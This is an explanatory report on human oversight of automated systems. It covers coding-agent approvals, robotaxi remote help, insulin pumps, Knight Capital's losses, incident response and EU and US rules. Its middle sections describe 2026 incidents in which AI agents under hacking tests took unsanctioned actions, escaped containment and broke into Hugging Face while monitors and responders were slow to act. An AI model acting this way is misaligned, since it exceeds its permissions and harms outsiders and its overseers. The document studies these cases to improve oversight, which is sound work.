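Presenting a finished plan and asking to begin made up 0.1% of Claude's actions in the logs, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. This is a good time to intervene because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

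Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or shared the work with them. An automatic scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in code that the agent wrote almost alone. If the scanner is right, users did not push back more often when the code had more security weaknesses.

The developers in *SWE-chat* were early users of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes it. Sessions that a user abandoned entirely may be missing, and those are likely to include some of the agents' worst failures.

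Logs cannot show whether people read what they approve, so in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary, but 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

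Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action, even though failures in their systems could injure someone. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others would struggle to work out how often they intervened. Wu and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general. Approval without close review may be more common than reported, because people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

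### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over, so people help it remotely. In **remote assistance**, a person responds to a request from the car or suggests a path, and the car keeps steering and braking itself. In **remote driving**, the person steers and brakes over a video link. Remote driving becomes dangerous as soon as the link slows down or fails, whereas a car using remote assistance can wait for a response.

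Alphabet's Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, relies on "fleet response" agents to answer queries from its cars, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

Robotaxi companies publish few figures on how often their cars need remote assistance. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. By the fan-out formula, one person could have handled 25 to 50 such cars if their requests never overlapped, so Cruise had some spare capacity.

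Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though each covers fewer in practice because some cars are always charging or parked. The ratio suggests that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. It also means that a small staff has to cope if many cars need help at once.

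### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's statement three days later, explains the cause. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

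An invented example shows how an occasional request can have this effect. Suppose each of 800 cars normally asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 400 requests an hour, or a little over three people's work, so eight assistants have plenty of spare capacity. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four. The cars now make 2,400 requests an hour, but the eight assistants can answer only 960. After ten minutes, 240 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

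This slightly overstates how much the queue grows, because a waiting car makes no new requests. But it also blocks the road. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult when remote staff handle each car separately and answer requests in the order they arrive.

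Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and sent requests for help in uncertain situations, as designed, but the company could not answer all the requests in time. Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

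Waymo set up its confirmation process when its service was much smaller, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). After the outage, it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This reduces the number of confirmation requests without adding staff. The change makes sense if confirmations rarely altered what the car did, but it removes a useful safeguard if people often answered "wait". Waymo could check how often that happened in its own records.

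Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in the field, told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle a failure on this scale. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a more serious problem. The mobile network that carries the requests might then fail as well.

### Insulin systems that leave automatic mode

The operator of an automated insulin system is usually the patient, who has to be ready to take over at any hour. When the system leaves automatic mode, the pump delivers a preset dose that doesn't respond to the patient's glucose, and the patient has to make any adjustments.

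Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system of this kind sold in the United States, left automatic mode when glucose sensor readings were missing or appeared unreliable. It also prompted the patient to do a finger-prick blood test if it had given the maximum dose for four hours or the minimum for two and a half, since the sensor might be wrong or the insulin might not be reaching the body. Meanwhile, it gave a cautious fixed dose. If the patient did not resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump switched to manual mode.

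A later system, Tandem's Control-IQ, returns to the preset dose after 20 minutes without sensor readings and resumes automatic control when the readings return. The patient may therefore not need to respond to a brief loss of signal.

Published trials of automated insulin delivery usually report the share of time spent in automatic mode. *Glucose Outcomes with the In-Home Use of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System* (Garg, Weinzimer and colleagues, 2017) reports medians of 88% for adults and 76% for adolescents over three months with the 670G. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 90% for Control-IQ.

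A system that is in automatic mode 90% of the time is still out of it for 2.4 hours a day. That could be one long sensor failure or a dozen short ones, and the difference matters to someone who has to get up at night to deal with them. To measure the burden on patients, studies would also need to report the number of alarms, finger-prick tests and exits from automatic mode, and how many occurred during sleep.

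People can use these systems quite differently outside trials. *Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop in the Real-World* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young people with the 670G. Their average time in automatic mode fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 84 people, and about a third stopped using automatic mode within the year, most often because of sensor problems.

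Patients who give up on automatic mode no longer get requests to restore it, so a manufacturer that counted only requests per patient would see an improvement even though those patients had gone back to doing the work by hand. Both studies examined an early device, and newer devices require less from their users.

### What a low intervention rate can mean

If staff correct 12 of the 10,000 decisions a system makes in a month, the system may be very reliable. The staff may also have stopped checking, or they may see mistakes but have no way to correct them. For example, an observer in a delivery-robot control room who can watch the robots but not move them will record no interventions, however badly the robots perform.

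Approval records can also miss cases in which someone should have intervened. In an experiment for *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of the unsafe requests they saw in a conventional prompt. A company's records would show each of those approvals as a case in which nobody needed to intervene.

Another program may also correct an AI system. *Wink* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that detects when a coding agent goes off course and redirects it. In a test with real users, the monitor reduced the number of times engineers had to intervene per session, although the agent itself was no more reliable than before.

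An organisation can test these explanations by planting errors and having someone independent recheck a random sample of decisions. Suppose it plants 50 errors among the 10,000 decisions, and they are as hard to spot as the real ones. If staff correct 20 of the 50, or 40%, their 12 corrections of real errors imply about 30 real errors, of which 18 got through. If they correct 48 of the 50, there were probably only 12 or 13 real errors, and the low intervention rate reflects a reliable system.

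To find out whether staff lack a way to correct errors, the organisation has to record which errors they notice as well as which they correct. If they notice 45 of the planted errors but correct only five, better training in spotting errors won't help them correct the other 40.

| | Reliable system | Inattentive operator | Missing lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in an independent sample | Few | Many | Many |
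| Planted errors that staff notice | Most | Few | Most |
| Planted errors that staff correct | Most | Few | Few |
| Other signs | Good results on hard cases too | Approvals within a second or two | Failed attempts, phone calls, workarounds |

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A reliable system gives its operators little reason to stay alert, so over time the explanation in the first column may give way to the one in the second, even if the intervention rate stays the same.

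For systems that ask for help, the organisation also needs to know how many requests went unanswered and how long the slowest answers took, because a yearly average would hardly reflect problems on one Saturday in December. It should measure interventions per difficult situation, such as a dark junction, as well as per mile or hour, because a fleet that moves to easier streets will need less help even if the system hasn't improved.

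### California's disengagement counts

The best-known public intervention figures come from California, where companies testing self-driving cars on public roads have had to report disengagements every year. A disengagement is a switch out of automated mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. News reports often divide a company's miles by its disengagements and rank companies by the result.

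The ranking is unreliable because each company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if their cars drive equally well. A car that spends the year on quiet suburban roads will also need fewer takeovers than one in central San Francisco. Companies can also test difficult new software in another state.

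Disengagement rates are also imprecise when they are based on only a few events. A company with two disengagements in 10,000 miles has an observed average of 5,000 miles between them, but because of chance, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,400 to 41,000 miles.

The disengagement count also leaves out remote assistance that does not end automated mode. For example, a car that waits ten minutes at a dark junction for someone to confirm that it may cross has not disengaged. As companies remove test drivers and rely on remote assistants, disengagements can fall towards zero while people still help the cars every day.

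## What must an organisation do to act on a warning?

When one person watches one machine with a stop button in reach, noticing a problem and stopping the machine are almost the same act. In a company, the alert may go to one person while another works out what it means and a third has permission to stop the system. Any of them can delay or drop the warning, and records of interventions leave out the warnings that nobody acted on.

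Suppose a monitor reports at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that a company's payment agent has sent money to 30 new bank accounts within an hour. The company needs to have answered several questions before then:

| Question | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| Who receives the alert? | A named owner, with a deputy, for every hour of the week |
| Who interprets it? | A threshold and the action staff must take when the agent crosses it |
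| Who may stop the agent? | Authority for the person on duty to stop it without asking |
| Who bears the cost? | Staff who can pay urgent invoices by hand, and a budget for the interruption |
| Who decides on restart? | Written conditions, and a named person who checks them |

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had decided very little of this for the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the regulator of American financial markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

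In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight computers that ran the program but missed the eighth, which still contained old, faulty code. Nobody checked the installation. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began to e-mail a group of employees about an error in the program, and it sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault, but the company had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

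When the market opened, the program kept placing orders for shares that customers had already received or sold. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool did not show the account's $2 million limit or alert them when the account passed it. The limit was not connected to the program, so the trading continued.

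Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new software from the seven computers where it was working, which activated the faulty code on those computers too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

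That is about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million, even if nobody knew what was wrong. Knight's staff were trying to diagnose the fault before stopping it. When a system does damage this quickly, operators should stop it first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

Reading the e-mails might not have been enough either, because they contained the program's name and a technical error but no instructions for responding. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included the messages in its monitoring or had a second person check the installation.

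### Slow detection and slow response

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show different ways an organisation can lose time in acting on a warning. In both, AI agents acted against outsiders without permission while an organisation was testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. They began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor raised an alert, and staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They declared an incident and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

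The other was the series of events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent's unauthorised internet access | Agents kept running |
| 27 June | A monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
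| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Opened an incident, took the service offline and began blocking the routes it had found |
| 7 July | | Resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led to evidence of the attack | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

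AISI responded quickly once it detected the agents' actions, but they had gone unnoticed for up to three days. Giving staff more authority to stop them would not have helped, because nobody knew about them. AISI says its general security monitoring picked up the activity after the fact. It is now adding real-time monitoring of each test that can block an action immediately.

Before the attack, OpenAI failed mainly in how it responded to warnings. A team had noticed the first signs about six weeks before the attack, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. By 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the agents had been communicating with one another, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. The leaders repaired a damaged service and restarted the tests without this information.

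OpenAI was also slow to detect the attack itself. The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. An organisation therefore needs to measure detection and response separately for each event, since its performance on either can vary between events, even a month apart.

It is uncertain whether a stop in June would have prevented the attack. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than the wording of OpenAI's report, in which the company writes only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents escaped through a different weakness in July, so ending a single test on 27 June might have changed little. A longer halt would have given the company time to look for other weaknesses.

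Someone outside AISI had to recognise and reject the agent's most dangerous attempt before the alert, so the institute's quick response was not what prevented harm in its own case either. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

### A named owner and a required action

Knight's e-mails went to a group, so each recipient could assume that somebody else was dealing with them. Each warning should have one owner at a time, who must acknowledge it. If the owner doesn't do so within a few minutes, the software should automatically alert their deputy.

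The owner also needs a rule for what to do when a warning arrives. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether the activity was serious enough to stop a test. The company has since written a stricter rule. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

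The new rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alert. The responders in June had found real activity and traced it to a real test. If staff are allowed to call an alert false because the activity looks harmless to them, the rule could lead to the same decision as before. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that staff must report upwards, with a response for each level of severity, which would leave less to individual judgement. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate in hindsight.

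Thirty minutes would be far too long for some systems. At Knight, a delay that long would have cost about $300 million. The time allowed for a decision has to depend on how quickly the system can cause harm. A trading program needs a limit that cuts it off automatically, with a person deciding afterwards whether to reconnect it.

### Cover at all hours

A company cannot rely on office hours to handle warnings, because agents that run all weekend can cause trouble then. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and the next came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. The alert of 19 July came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI had people on call. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on a Saturday and the alert came on a Tuesday, though AISI does not blame the weekend for the delay.

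A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays and illness. An on-call rota is cheaper because people can sleep until an alert wakes them, but the time they then need to get to a computer and understand the problem adds to the total in the timing condition. If that takes 20 minutes and the agent can do serious damage in ten, the system has to pause itself and let the person decide whether to resume. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert.

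A small company that can't afford either arrangement can still switch its agent off overnight, or restrict the agent's permissions during those hours so that staff could repair any misuse the next morning.

### Authority to stop without permission

If the person on duty has to phone a manager before stopping a system, the call may take longer than understanding the problem. The company should write down which systems that person may stop, how, and for how long, and check that their login lets them do it.

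An organisation can grant this authority more easily if it limits how long the stop lasts. It might let the person on duty pause the payment agent for two hours without asking anyone, provided they tell the finance manager within ten minutes. Only a longer pause would need the manager's approval. If the manager does not answer the phone, the agent still stays paused for the two hours and sends no more money out of the company.

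Giving people the authority to intervene does not ensure that they will. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button, although they needed no special knowledge or permission to use it. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Until the employee arrived, stopping the escalator was nobody's particular job.

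### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI also shows how often people don't use an available way to stop a system. The reports come from the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue whose editors say it captures only a fraction of incidents.

The two language models that classified the incidents recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. A stop counted as available if somebody could have activated it, either by pressing a switch or by using a legal power. It counted as possible but absent if somebody would first have had to build the technology or create the authority to use it. The results were:

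| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents, although more than a third of those had a usable stop. Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops, and a company, an online platform, a regulator or a court made the rest.

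The pattern is different for systems that act over many steps with little supervision, such as software agents, robots and self-driving cars. Perez's figures imply that something stopped 38 of the 120 incidents involving these systems. In 47 of the other 82, a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the remaining 35 the technology or authority to stop the system was missing. Among simpler tools that do not act by themselves, a stop was available but unused in only about a quarter of the unstopped incidents. An organisation that runs these more autonomous systems should therefore be at least as concerned about whether anyone will use a stop as about whether one exists.

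These numbers are rough. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed less often on how autonomous it was, and in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

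His definition of a stop can also be hard to apply. He does not count a withdrawal made after the harm is complete, so he recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one colliding with a small child. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. He also classed deepfakes and similar material as cases of missing authority, which accounts for part of the 506. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of a reliable filter would move many of those cases to the last row.

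If a night-shift worker pauses an agent before it does any damage, the event will probably never appear in the database, so the true share of faults that people stop could be much higher than 20%.

### Why people hesitate to stop a system

When an employee stops a system, colleagues can see the problems this causes, such as late invoices or a missed deadline. If the stop prevents an accident, there is no accident to point to afterwards. If the employee lets the system run, usually nothing goes wrong. An employee may therefore have good personal reasons to wait even when stopping would be better for the organisation.

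The harm may also fall on somebody else. If OpenAI had stopped in June, it would have lost some testing time, whereas the attack in July damaged Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Perez points out that the developer of a model usually knows the most about its dangers and also has the most to lose from stopping it. The dates alone can't show whether such pressures influenced the decision of 27 June. An organisation can reduce these pressures by giving the authority to stop to someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the system's output.

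Needless stops do damage too. Anthropic objected to the order that led it to withdraw two models in June 2026, arguing that the method of bypassing their safeguards was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Some users were without the models for nearly three weeks. Because the government published no specific finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the stop was justified.

The rule for when a system should ask for help also applies to pauses, with the cost of the pause replacing the cost of help. Suppose pausing the payment agent for an hour costs €500 in late fees and overtime, while a real fault would cost €50,000 in that hour. Staff should then pause it whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If they pause for 20 alerts and only one is real, the company spends €10,000 on pauses and avoids a €50,000 loss, which leaves it €40,000 better off. It would be a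 mistake to criticise staff for the 19 needless pauses.

If a pause cost €20,000 instead, the threshold would rise to 40%. Staff would then need a better monitor or a milder intervention, such as holding payments to new accounts while letting other payments through.

### People who can do the work by hand

A company can also make stopping less disruptive by preparing to work without the system. Suppose the payment agent handles 400 invoices a day and three clerks can each pay 50 by hand. Together they can pay 150, so the company needs to keep an up-to-date list of which payments come first. The clerks also need their own bank logins, because staff may have just revoked the agent's.

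Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities plan for a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, enough to assess patients in order of urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Staff cannot realistically provide full service if the AI system does the work of dozens of people. Even the minimum has to be realistic, because clerks who have not paid an invoice by hand for two years will probably manage fewer than 50 a day. Regular practice keeps up their skills and shows the organisation how much they can do.

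### Drills

An organisation can test whether a stop works before it needs one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a **stand-down drill**, in which staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has lost access to all systems and has stopped acting. Staff should test agents together if they normally work together. The article, a short commentary, argues that no agent should have access to an organisation's systems until it has passed the drill. It gives no results from such drills, but Khan's finding that agents' actions could still finish after a cancellation is a good reason to run them. For the payment agent, staff should check the bank's records, because the agent's screen may show "stopped" while a payment is still going through.

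A fuller drill also tests the people. Someone sends a realistic alert at an unannounced hour and records how long each step takes. Suppose the owner understands the alert after 30 minutes, then spends 45 minutes reaching a manager who can approve the stop. Pausing the agent takes another two minutes, and the last payment goes out seven minutes later, 84 minutes after the alert. If the time to harm is an hour, the company has failed the drill, but it would have passed with 21 minutes to spare if the owner had not needed permission. Training the owner to read alerts faster would have saved less time.

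Some drills should use an alert that turns out to be harmless, so that staff also practise checking the evidence and resuming normal operation. If every drill ends in a shutdown, staff may learn to shut the system down without looking at the evidence.

Drills can cause accidents. One weekend in October 2011, Knight used test data to practise recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Every drill should end with a check that everything is back to normal.

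### Reviewing an incident

After that loss, Knight restricted the system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a check of test data to its recovery checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would prevent the same problem from recurring.

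A useful review looks for the same weakness elsewhere. AISI's alert concerned one agent, but staff went through all 122 runs and began checking earlier tests for similar behaviour they might have missed. AISI also reviewed its own decisions and concluded that it had once had good reasons to give agents open internet access, but had been too slow to reconsider this as the models became more capable.

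Reviews should include warnings that staff dismissed, even if nothing bad followed. If OpenAI had discussed the alert of 27 June on the following Monday with the team that had seen similar behaviour in May, the two groups might have realised they were seeing the same problem. A monthly meeting about dismissed alerts would give people a chance to make such connections.

Outside reviewers can check whether an organisation is judging itself too leniently. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour, and AISI plans a similar review with METR. The Next Web reports that Delangue wants to go further and require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such records would let other organisations look for the same problem in their own agents, although companies would first have to remove passwords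 and anything else that could help an attacker.

### Deciding on restart

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it opened the incident of 5 July. By then it had closed the routes it knew the agents had used, but it had not established that the agents could no longer get out, and they reached the internet again the next day.

It is better to write restart conditions before an incident, when nobody is waiting for the system to come back. For the payment agent, they might be:

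- Staff can reproduce the fault, and the repaired agent no longer makes it.
- Somebody has tried to produce the same harm in other ways and failed.
- The monitor now detects the fault early enough for a person to stop it.
- Staff have compared the agent's list of payments with the bank's.
- The agent starts with small payments to known suppliers, and a stated event, such as one payment to the wrong account, will stop it again.

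If nobody can find the cause, the company cannot meet the first condition. It can keep the agent off or restart it with permissions so narrow that the same fault could do little damage. It should not treat a few days without a recurrence as proof that the fault is gone, especially if the fault appeared only once in several months.

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has approved each type of work separately, with network restrictions and requirements for monitoring and review. It did not automatically restart even the lower-risk hacking tests, and it is specifying who may approve a restart. None of the 40 laws, standards and company frameworks Perez examined settles who may do so and on what evidence, so for now each organisation has to decide for itself.

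Like the person who stops the system, and for the same reason, the person who approves the restart should understand the system without being responsible for its output. In a small company, that may be impossible. The owner of a ten-person firm will probably make both decisions, but can still ask the firm's accountant to check the payments against the written conditions before the agent runs again.

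## What do laws and official guidance require?

Existing laws deal more with stopping an AI system than with restarting it. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules, with oversight duties for many kinds of system. Financial regulators wrote narrower rules for trading programs years earlier. Governments have also published advice on AI agents, and American politicians have proposed shutdown requirements for the most powerful models, but neither binds AI companies.

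### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classes as **high-risk**. Annex III lists one group by use, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I adds a second group, products such as medical devices that already need safety approval. The lender's loan-scoring model would be high-risk if it scores private individuals. The program that checks head scans for bleeding would also be high-risk. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside both groups, even if it could lose a lot of money. Cars mainly follow their own rules, such as UN Regulation No. 157.

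None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 is addressed to the **provider**, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build some of the necessary measures into the system and leave others to the **deployer**, the organisation that uses it. The people who do the overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

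- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect abnormal behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The words "in a safe state" oblige the provider to work out what a safe halt is. A stop button that left an insulin user without insulin for hours would be very unlikely to qualify. The duty about over-reliance is much weaker because it concerns only awareness. The Volvo drivers crashed even though they had received instructions about their car's limits and reminders to watch the road.

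The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Those authorities can detain people, so the waiver is available where a false match could do some of the worst harm.

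Article 14 leaves a lot for companies to work out. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline of more than 30 pages on this article alone.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, since even a well-designed stop button is useless if nobody has the job of using it. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A lender would presumably need to keep them longer, since a borrower may take more than a year to default.

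The strongest duty is to stop using a system when the deployer has reason to consider that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer does not need proof or the provider's agreement, but it must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

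This duty protects the lender's applicants more than the lender itself. The Act lets the lender tolerate fifty extra bad loans a week, which are a commercial loss. But if the model wrongly refuses applicants because of their ethnic origin, the lender must suspend it, since those refusals may violate a fundamental right. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law.

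Neither article specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene, how many systems one person may oversee or what share of errors overseers must catch. A hospital could assign oversight to a trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the scan program, but schedule so many scans that the radiologist has 15 seconds for each. An authority could argue that this radiologist lacks the "necessary support", but it would have to decide for itself how many seconds are enough.

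### Trading rules that name the lever

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018. Under Article 12, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one program's orders and leave the others in place. Compliance staff must have constant access to the cancellation control or to someone who has it. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

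SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to American brokers with access to an exchange. It requires automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must generally keep these checks under its own direct control and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not require a control that cancels all orders.

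These rules are easier to test than a general duty of oversight because each names an action and a result that somebody can observe:

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders (EU trading rules) | Place orders on the exchanges' test systems, use the control and count the orders left |
| Raise an alert within five seconds (EU trading rules) | Trigger the event and time the alert |
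| Reject orders above a limit (Rule 15c3-5) | Submit an order above the limit in a test environment |
| Let people oversee the system effectively (AI Act) | No single test; planted errors measure part of it |

Testing is also easier in trading than in other work. The exchange keeps its own record of each order, whereas radiology has no equivalent record of missed bleeds. Each order is also a separate message, and cancelling it before anyone has accepted it usually does little damage.

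Part of the AI Act could still be tested like the trading rules. An inspector can press the stop button that Article 14 requires, then check independent records to see whether the system halted and what state it left its work in. Testing the power to override an output involves testing people as well as software, because a reviewer with a working "reject" button may still fail to notice when an output should be rejected.

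Rule 15c3-5 is precise and was already in force when Knight Capital's trading program failed in 2012, but the SEC found that the company had broken it. One simulated order above the account's limit might have shown that the limit was not connected to the trading program. The rule also lets brokers choose their own limits, so a broker can pass every test with a limit that is far too high.

### Official advice on AI agents

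Guidance on AI agents is more detailed than the AI Act about when a person should approve an action. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom start by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

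A low-risk task can still lead to a harmful action. In one of the guidance's examples, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend requiring human approval for other actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

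The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The guidance also recommends that an agent stop and escalate when it is unsure. But the agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about unfamiliar rules, so a fixed list of actions that require approval is needed for cases where an agent does not ask. It is less clear how the recommendation about who decides applies to tools such as Anthropic's coding agent, where people write the rules but a separate AI model judges whether an action breaks them.

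The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and does not rank them, so a small company has to work out which to adopt first. It reports no measurements of how well the recommendations work together. The agencies say that methods for evaluating agents are still developing, and advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until those methods mature.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, published further advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The centre advises organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. For higher-risk work, it advises them to name who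 is responsible for the agent, monitor the agent in real time and be able to intervene.

Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and to the computers that run its model. Even an agent that ignores a command to stop cannot choose its next step without the model.

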